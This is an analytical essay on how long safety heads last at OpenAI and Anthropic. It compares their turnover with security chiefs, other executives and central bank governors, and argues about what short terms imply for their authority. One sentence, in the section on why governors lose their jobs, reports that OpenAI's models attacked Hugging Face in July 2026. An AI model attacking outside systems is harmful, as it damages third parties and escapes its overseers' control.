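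Suppose five safety heads start on the same day. Three leave, after 6, 9 and 12 months, and the other two are still in the job after two years. The three finished terms average 9 months, but the average for all five will be at least 15 months, because the remaining two have already served 24 months each.

A better method is to add up all the months served in the post, including unfinished terms, and divide by the number of departures. In the example, the five people have served a total of 75 months and three have left, which gives an average of 25 months. The method assumes that the chance of leaving is about the same every month, which is only roughly true, since few people resign in their first weeks.

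OpenAI's preparedness post had a named head for about 23 months: 9 under Madry, 8 under Candela and 6 under Scandinaro. This total excludes the vacancy, when there was no head who could leave. Dividing the total by the three departures gives an average of just under 8 months, which matches a simple average of the three terms because all three had ended.

Scandinaro's departure is the least certain of the three, because OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it. He most likely gave up the post in July, so the best estimate of average tenure is 8 months. If he still led the team at the end of November, he had served nearly 10 months, and the post would have 27 occupied months and only two departures, an average of 13.5 months per departure. Averaging only the two finished terms would give 8.5 months, but it would leave out a current holder who had already served longer than either predecessor.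 If the evidence for his term stops at the end of July and he had not yet left, the average is 11.5 months.

The estimate of average tenure is very rough, because three departures in 23 months give a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of under 3 months to about 3 years.

### Results by lab and post

| Lab and post | Occupied months | Departures | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, preparedness | 23 | 3 | 8 |
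| OpenAI, superalignment (two co-leads) | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI, alignment under Schulman | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| OpenAI, safety systems | 29 | 2 | 14.5 |
| **OpenAI, all posts** | **91** | **9** | **10** |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | 38 | 1 | 38 |
| Anthropic, alignment science under Leike | 17 | none known | no figure |
| Anthropic, stress-testing | 18 | 1 | 18 |
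| Anthropic, safeguards research | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| **Anthropic, all posts** | **85** | **3** | **28** |

The figures for single posts mean very little, and several cover only one person. The totals are somewhat more informative. Safety heads stayed about 10 months on average at OpenAI and nearly three times as long at Anthropic.

The choice of method matters much more for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's three finished terms average about 14 months, half the corrected figure, because that average excludes Kaplan's and Leike's long, unfinished terms. OpenAI has only one unfinished term, Jain's, so its average barely changes. Comparing only finished terms therefore makes the two labs look much more alike than they are.

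Anthropic's figures also depend heavily on how a few people are counted. If Hubinger replaced Leike as head of alignment science, there were four departures and the average falls to 21 months. Kaplan and McCandlish were founders who did the officer's job while holding another role. Without them, the average is about 23 months, or 16 if Leike has also left his post. All these figures are higher than OpenAI's.

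Chance could still explain the gap. If both labs lost safety heads at the same rate, OpenAI would have nine or more of the twelve departures about one time in eleven. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence for a real difference because it treats the departures as independent, although Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever.

The same calculation isn't possible for Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, because the public record has too few dates for their safety heads.

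### Security chiefs at other companies

The chief information security officer, who protects a company's computer systems and data, has a job a little like a safety head's. Both look for weaknesses in things other people have built and sometimes ask colleagues to delay a profitable product. Security chiefs also often report to an executive with competing priorities. Of 662 surveyed between April and November 2025, 64 per cent reported to IT leadership, according to IANS Research's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026).

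Published figures for how long security chiefs stay vary widely. Sophos cites an estimate of 18 to 26 months drawn from several industry sources. EMA, a technology analyst firm, mentions an often-quoted average of 32 months but warns that this number oversimplifies the matter. Socket's *Survey finds over half of CISOs manage 10 security areas* puts time in the role at about 39 months. Sophos and Socket sell security products and may like to stress how hard their customers' jobs are.

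The security chiefs in the IANS survey reported an average tenure of nine years, which seems to contradict all three. But this is more likely their total time as security chiefs, in which case it can't be compared with time in a single post. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, took it to mean nine years at one company. That is hard to believe, because MSSP Alert also reported that 70 per cent of them had held the role at more than one company, and nine years at each would make for extremely long careers in a fairly young profession.

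Average tenure also depends on whether a survey counts finished terms or, as IANS did, asks people who are still in the job. Surveying current holders causes two opposite errors. It makes terms look short, because people can report only the time they have served so far. But it is also more likely to catch long-serving people, because someone who stays five years is there for five annual surveys. The errors cancel out if the chance of leaving is constant and the profession isn't growing. In a growing profession, many people have only just started, so the average comes out too low. Estimates combined from several sources, such as the one Sophos cites, may mix both kinds of count.

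By all of these estimates, safety heads at OpenAI leave much sooner than security chiefs. They stay 10 months on average, compared with 18 to 39 months for security chiefs in the three lower estimates. The average for Anthropic's safety heads is within that range, or just below it on the least favourable count.

Security chiefs have their own reasons to leave. Just over half of those IANS surveyed said the scope of their job was no longer fully manageable, and nearly seven in ten were open to a move within a year. EMA noted that American regulators personally sued the security chief of the software company SolarWinds in October 2023, in a case that was not dismissed until November 2025. No safety head at an AI lab is known to have faced a similar case.

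Short terms are also common in jobs unrelated to risk. Chief marketing officers stay 2.6 years, according to MediaPost's *CMO Tenure Inches Up To 2.6 Years* (2026), compared with a median of four years in 2010. MediaPost asks whether this is because the job is high-pressure or because it leads to a better one, and the same question applies to safety heads.

Most of these security and marketing chiefs work at companies older and more stable than an AI lab, so the executives who worked alongside OpenAI's safety heads are a better comparison.

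### OpenAI's other executives

By mid-August 2026, 12 executives had left OpenAI that year, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. The data-centre chief left soon afterwards. At least 12 senior executives left in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. The two counts may use different definitions of an executive.

Safety staff were a minority of the people leaving OpenAI. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counted at least 11 departures of executives and project leaders between April and mid-July, including Heidecke and Achiam. Three others had run Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and all three went to Meta.

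| Executive | Post at OpenAI | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap | Chief financial officer | about 4 years | Became chief operating officer |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | about 4 years | Reassignment |
| Brad Lightcap | Special projects | 4 months | Resignation |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer | up to 15 months | Reassignment |
| Kevin Weil | Head of OpenAI for Science | about 7 months | Group broken up, resignation |
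| Fidji Simo | Head of applications | 6 to 18 months | Stepped down because of illness |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | 8 months | Departure, with a successor named |
| Barret Zoph | Head of enterprise sales | about 5 months | Departure |

Lightcap's and Zoph's tenures come from Forlini's *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026), Weil's from Mint's *Srinivas Narayanan, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles* (2026), and Dresser's from Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026).

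The median of these eight terms is between 7 and 12 months, depending on when in 2025 Simo started, compared with 9 months for the nine finished safety terms at OpenAI. Dresser, who had run Slack before she joined OpenAI, stayed about as long as Candela. In April she had also taken over most of Lightcap's duties as chief operating officer, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), four months before she announced her departure.

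But the table includes only executives who left, which makes terms look short. Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026) offers a slightly better sample because it covers four senior hires whether or not they left: Simo, Dresser, the marketing chief Kate Rouch and the finance chief Sarah Friar. Only Friar was still in her original role in August 2026. Fortune dates the start of this hiring to about two years earlier. If all four had started as early as that allows, they would have served about 70 months in total, with three departures. That is at most about 23 months per departure, more than twice the figure for OpenAI's safety heads.

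Two of those three departures were for health reasons, so they are little evidence about the jobs. Excluding them makes the gap much wider. However, some of the safety heads may also have left for private reasons, and nobody outside the company can exclude those departures.

A third approach is to check how many of the people who held senior posts on one day still held them a few months later. On 1 April 2026 OpenAI had at least ten prominent executives outside safety: Altman, Brockman, Pachocki, Chen, Simo, Lightcap, Friar, Dresser, Rouch and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. By the end of August, four of them (Simo, Lightcap, Dresser and Rouch) had given up their posts. Heidecke, Scandinaro and probably Glaese headed safety teams on 1 April, and all three had changed jobs by the end of August, Glaese through a promotion.

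This again suggests that safety heads moved on faster, but three people is a very small sample. Altman and Brockman, as co-founders, were also unlikely to leave, and four of the remaining eight lost or gave up their posts. The period was unusual too, since Axios attributed the summer's changes more to strategy than to the usual competition for AI staff.

Executives can keep their posts but lose some of their responsibilities. 智东西 reported that Friar's role in important financial decisions had shrunk and that colleagues had left her out of some key meetings.

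### Research and product heads

Most safety heads rank below a chief financial officer, so they are closer in seniority to people who run a single product or research programme. At OpenAI, those people's posts have often ended in the same ways as safety heads' posts. Weil had led his science group for about seven months when OpenAI distributed it among other research teams in April 2026. The roughly ten people behind its main product joined the team for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Bill Peebles, who led the video generator Sora, announced his departure the same day, after OpenAI had discontinued the app.

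The data-centre chief's job also ended much as the preparedness post did. OpenAI had essentially divided his work among three other executives by the time he left, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Data centres are central to the company's business, so it evidently breaks up important jobs outside safety too.

OpenAI's most senior research post has changed hands less often than its head of preparedness post. Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024 and still held the post in October 2026. Over a similar period, three people led preparedness, and the post was also vacant for a long time. Below the chief scientist, research also lost people quickly. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Zoph, then a vice president of research, both left in 2024.

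Some of the longest-serving executives at the other labs are founders. Forlini reported that Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, about 16 years after he helped found DeepMind. No safety head could have served nearly as long, because most of these posts date from 2023 or later. At Anthropic, McCandlish was probably chief technology officer for about two years or more. According to The Next Web, only two of OpenAI's 11 co-founders, Altman and Brockman, remained in April 2026, while Anthropic still had all seven. Anthropic therefore seems to keep both its safety heads and its other leaders longer than OpenAI does.

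## Whether turnover is evidence of weak authority

OpenAI's safety heads have stayed in post for about 10 months on average, and observers often conclude that they have little authority. The argument has three steps:

1. A safety head whom the chief executive can move at will cannot safely oppose the chief executive.
2. Frequent moves show that the chief executive can move safety heads at will.
3. Safety heads therefore have little authority.

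### Where the argument fails

An executive whose boss can move her at any time may still object freely if losing the job would do her little harm. Madry, whom Infobae described as still on leave from MIT in October 2026, could have gone back to teaching after a quarrel with Altman. A chief executive who removes a respected person also risks resignations among colleagues and will face questions from reporters. Fear of removal matters most for an executive with no other position and no outside reputation.

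Frequent turnover does not show who decided that each person should leave. Of the nine finished terms at OpenAI whose length is known, five ended in resignation. The other four ended in three reassignments and one dissolved team, which the company could have imposed, though Candela says he wanted to go. OpenAI also advertised the preparedness job as employment at will, which already shows that it can remove a safety head, however long that person has served. Short terms could at most show that the company often uses this power.

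Inferring weak authority from turnover also confuses authority with independence. Under OpenAI's rules, the head of preparedness gives advice, and a decade in the post would not change that. A head with a real veto might stop two launches in six months and then lose the job. Turnover is some evidence about whether safety heads dare to object, but very little evidence about the effect of their objections.

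### What economists learned from central banks

Economists have tested a similar argument on central bank governors. A governor often wants higher interest rates than the government does, because high rates hold down inflation but also slow the economy. A government that can easily replace the governor may get the lower rates it wants.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers 21 industrial and 51 developing countries between 1950 and 1989. It scores each bank's legal independence from 0 to 1, using 16 features of the law such as the length of the governor's term and who could dismiss him. It also counts how often the governor changed, because practice may differ from the law. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but governors lasted about a year on average. By custom, the governor offered to resign whenever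 the government or the finance minister changed.

The three economists expected turnover to indicate dependence only above about 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, or one new governor every four to five years. Elections in most countries are at least four years apart, so a governor who leaves within four years serves for less time than the politicians who can replace him.

Developing countries that changed central bank governors often tended to have high inflation, while their scores for legal independence made no detectable difference. One extra change every two years was associated with an estimated rise in inflation from, say, 10 to about 30 per cent. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation, and turnover had no reliable connection with it. None of those countries had changed governors more than about once every five years, so there was little variation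 in turnover to study.

Iceland had the lowest turnover of central bank governors among the industrial countries and the highest inflation. A governor who does what the government wants can keep the job for a long time, and Cukierman and his co-authors thought this probably explained the very low turnover in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) summarises a later study by Ennser-Jedenastik, which found that governors with ties to the ruling party stayed longer. Kaplan's long term as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is therefore weak evidence that his post is powerful. He may have real influence, or he and Amodei may agree.

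### Why governors lose their jobs

Inflation could also cause turnover, since a government may fire a central bank governor because prices are rising. Cukierman and colleagues found some evidence of effects in both directions. High turnover in one decade predicted high inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted high turnover.

Axel Dreher, Jakob de Haan and Jan-Egbert Sturm took this objection further in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007). Using data from 137 countries for 1970 to 2004, they found that a central bank governor was more likely to lose the post in a year with high inflation, an election or political instability, and late in the term. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries. They concluded that turnover was a poor indicator of central bank independence.

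In *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), the same economists, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, studied only governors who left before their legal term ended. They again found that elections and instability made early departure more likely, as did a large amount of private credit relative to the economy. Inflation was no longer among the causes they listed, so it is less certain that inflation itself makes governors lose their jobs. But both papers show that governors often leave because of events outside the bank.

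An AI lab might likewise replace its safety head after an accident. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks at most before Scandinaro apparently gave up the preparedness post. There is no public evidence that OpenAI moved him because of the attack, but if it did, his short term would reflect a safety failure and not necessarily a lack of authority.

Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, got clearer results by counting early exits and checking whether the new governor came from the executive branch of government. Only early exits and replacement by government allies increased inflation.

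Bolhuis and his co-authors read news reports about 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, and judged 38 per cent of the changes to be politically motivated. The governors who left in those cases had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. After a politically motivated change, interest rates fell and inflation rose. Short terms and political interference tend to go together, but the reasons for a change are more informative than the length of the term.

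Many early exits probably have innocent causes. Central Banking's *Governors at four in five central banks left before their term ended* reports a survey in which 24 of 30 central banks had at least one governor leave before their term ended in the previous 20 years, 46 governors in all. Another article in the trade publication, *Median bank has had four governors in past 20 years*, commented that turnover "probably does not reflect independence".

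In Turkey, the reason for one central bank governor's dismissal was obvious. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan fired Naci Ağbal in March 2021, just over a day after the bank had sharply raised interest rates. Ağbal had been governor for four months, and a former politician replaced him, according to Central Banking's *Turkish president fires third central bank governor in a row*.

No safety head at OpenAI is known to have lost the post within days of opposing a launch. The company also filled these posts with people from safety teams rather than from sales or product management. Candela, Weng, Heidecke and Jain had all worked in OpenAI's safety teams, and Scandinaro came from one at Anthropic. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI was replacing stubborn safety heads with docile ones, although someone with a safety background can still be docile.

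OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is the closest known parallel to the Turkish case, though none of them headed a safety function. They had raised concerns internally about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said it did not fire them for raising these concerns.

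### The limits of the comparison

Central bank law usually sets a governor's term, so researchers can tell when a governor leaves early. Safety heads normally have no fixed term, so their exits can't be classed as early in the same way. Governors also make or help make decisions, while most safety heads advise. Countries publish their inflation rates, but no lab publishes a comparable measure of how dangerous its conduct is, so nobody can check whether turnover among safety heads makes that conduct more dangerous.

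The threshold doesn't transfer to AI labs either. OpenAI's safety posts have changed hands about 1.2 times per year of service, more often than the governorship of Argentina's central bank, at 0.93. Anthropic's rate is about 0.4, also well above the threshold of 0.25. Taken literally, the test would class both labs with the least independent central banks. A more likely explanation is that people at young companies change jobs faster than central bankers do.

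### Other causes of short terms

Competition for staff should lead safety executives to resign and take similar jobs at rival companies. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that Joshua Achiam's exit in July 2026 came after several other OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic. But all three sole heads of preparedness, Madry, Candela and Scandinaro, took other work inside OpenAI when they gave up the post, so a rival's offer can't explain why any of their terms ended. Competition should also strengthen a safety head's position, because a company that fears losing her has a reason to listen to her.

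If safety heads left because they were promoted, their next jobs should have been bigger. That holds for Glaese at OpenAI and Hubinger at Anthropic. It may hold for Madry, though accounts of his move differ. It doesn't hold for Candela, who became an intern, or Scandinaro, who moved to a subject that had been only one part of his old job. Promotion therefore explains a minority of the short terms.

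Exhausted people tend to take time off or look for a less demanding job. Altman had advertised the preparedness post as stressful, Weng said she was ready for a reset, and Candela wanted to write code instead of managing people. However, Schulman went straight to a competitor, which most tired people would not do. Exhaustion is also hard to separate from weak authority, because someone who is responsible for preventing a catastrophe but can't get the staff or computing power to do it will probably tire sooner than someone who can.

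Company growth does not explain safety heads' short terms well, because Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI, yet its safety heads seem to have stayed longer. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's had risen from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. Growth may still shorten terms at a company whose leaders quarrel or change their plans often.

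General churn is the best-supported rival explanation. If churn explained everything, the heads of finance, sales and computing would leave as quickly as the heads of safety. Many did leave. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, announced that he would leave on 15 November to start something new (India TV News, *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*, 2026). ETV Bharat reported that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. But the available comparisons suggest that safety heads left somewhat faster than other executives, perhaps twice as fast, so churn probably explains much of their turnover but not all of it.

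### How much a short term should change our minds

An example with invented numbers shows why the other executives matter. In it, 50 of 100 safety posts have little authority, the other 50 have a lot, and we don't know which are which.

In a stable company, 40 of the 50 weak posts lose their holder within a year, compared with 15 of the 50 strong ones. Of these 55 short terms, 40 are in weak posts, so a short term should raise our estimate of the probability that the post is weak from 50 per cent to 73 per cent (40/55).

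Now suppose that everyone in the company changes jobs quickly. Within a year, 45 of the 50 people in weak posts leave them, as do 35 of the 50 in strong posts. Of these 80 short terms, 45 are in weak posts, so a short term should raise our estimate of the probability that a post is weak only from 50 to 56 per cent.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

odds of weakness after a short term = odds before × (chance of a short term if the post is weak ÷ chance of a short term if it is strong)

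The ratio in brackets is about 2.7 in the stable company and 1.3 in the high-turnover one. High turnover across a company makes short terms common even in posts with strong authority, which pushes the ratio towards 1, where a short term is not evidence of weak or strong authority.

Several short terms in a row are better evidence than one. After three, the estimate would reach 95 per cent in the stable company but only 68 per cent in the less stable one. These figures assume that each exit has separate causes. At OpenAI, the same chief executive and series of reorganisations contributed to several of the exits, so the later ones add less evidence than this calculation suggests.

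How a term ends can matter much more. Suppose the company fires 10 of the 50 executives in weak posts, but only 1 of the 50 in strong posts, within days of their objecting to a launch. One such dismissal would raise the estimated probability that the post is weak to 10/11, or 91 per cent. This would hold even in the company that reorganises often, since ordinary reorganisations seldom remove a safety head within days of an objection.

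OpenAI is probably between the two invented companies, because its other executives also leave quickly, though perhaps not as quickly as its safety heads. The safety heads' short terms should therefore make us moderately more suspicious that their posts are weak, but they wouldn't be enough to convince someone who had good reasons to think otherwise.

### The costs of turnover

Turnover can do harm whatever its cause. A safety head who leaves for a better job takes as much knowledge with her as one the company pushed out. Other researchers in OpenAI's Preparedness department left soon after Madry's reassignment, according to Mint. OpenAI later asked Madry to come back.

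Frequent turnover also discourages long projects. Cukierman and his co-authors argued that a governor who expects to leave soon is reluctant to start policies that take years to pay off. Consistent with this, they found that frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation, and that it made no further difference whether governors left before their legal terms ended. A safety head who expects to be gone within a year has the same reason to prefer a quick test of the next model to a new testing method that needs two years of work.

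The Preparedness Framework may be an example. OpenAI had made revising the framework part of Scandinaro's job, but it announced a rewrite in August 2026, shortly after he apparently gave up the post. The rewrite would have had to start without a head of preparedness, or with one who had moved to other work.

Vacancies are the easiest of these problems to avoid, and OpenAI can evidently arrange a handover for work it considers urgent. When Katti announced his departure, OpenAI had already chosen Uday Ruddarraju to run the computing organisation and Richard Ho to take over a smaller group that Katti had led. Katti was to stay on as an adviser. By contrast, OpenAI had no named head of preparedness for about a third of the post's first three years.

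Some turnover is useful, because a new safety head may notice a danger that the last one had grown used to, and a company should be able to replace someone who is bad at the job. Too few safety heads have come and gone at AI labs to measure whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But a planned handover after two or three years would keep most of the benefits without leaving the post empty.

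### Protecting safety heads from removal

A fixed term is the most obvious protection. Cukierman and his co-authors gave a central bank the top score on term length if its governor served more than eight years, and zero if the term was under four years or lasted only as long as the appointer wished. OpenAI's head of preparedness would have scored zero, and so would Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because Anthropic's policy sets no term for the job.

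Fixed terms often fail to protect central bank governors from early removal. In the 1992 study, the legal length of the term and the decade together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in actual turnover. In 2019 Erdoğan forced out Turkey's central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, before the end of his four-year term, then told lawmakers that officials had to support his view that high interest rates cause inflation, BNN Bloomberg reported. But Poland's government faced "major legal hurdles" in trying to remove its central bank's governor, according to Central Banking.

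At an AI lab, a fixed term would be set by an employment contract, which the company could usually break by paying the rest of the salary. Two years at $555,000 is a small sum for a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The term might still help, because a chief executive would have to buy out the safety head openly instead of describing the change as a routine reassignment.

Requiring the board's consent to remove the safety head would probably do more. The chief executive would have to give the directors a reason, and they could ask the safety head for her side. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could take on this role. Central banks offer little evidence of how well this would work, because their boards rarely remove governors and the power usually lies with the head of state or another part of government. The chief executive could also still cut the safety head's staff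 or computing power.

Protection from removal can make appointments more political. Bolhuis and his co-authors cite Ioannidou and others, who found that reforms strengthening central bank independence were associated with more politically motivated appointments of governors. A government that can't easily fire a governor has more reason to choose a compliant one. The same could happen at a lab, so a board that must approve the removal of a safety head should also approve the appointment.

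Public notice of changes is the easiest protection for a lab to offer. A lab could promise to announce within a week that a safety head had left the post, who would take over, and why. The stated reason would often be bland, but outsiders would know when the post was empty. Without reports from newspapers and central banks at the time, Bolhuis and colleagues could not have judged why governors left. Publicity can also make a removal harmful to the person who orders it. Turkey's currency fell sharply after Erdoğan fired Ağbal, but the risk did not deter him, though he had already dismissed two other governors and presumably knew of it.

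Outside assessors depend less on the chief executive's goodwill, because the lab doesn't employ them. The Hindustan Times article reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but had advised its own employees not to share details of how its models are built. OpenAI had run a trial with METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, feared that staff would now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

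A company could also protect safety advice rather than the person who gives it. In the industrial countries that Cukierman and his co-authors studied, legal limits on how much the central bank could lend to the government helped to explain inflation, but the rules on appointing and dismissing governors did not. A governor could point to such a limit however long he had been in office. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a fixed limit on risk, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2023 and loosened in 2025. It would help only if the chief executive could not change it as easily as he could replace the safety head.
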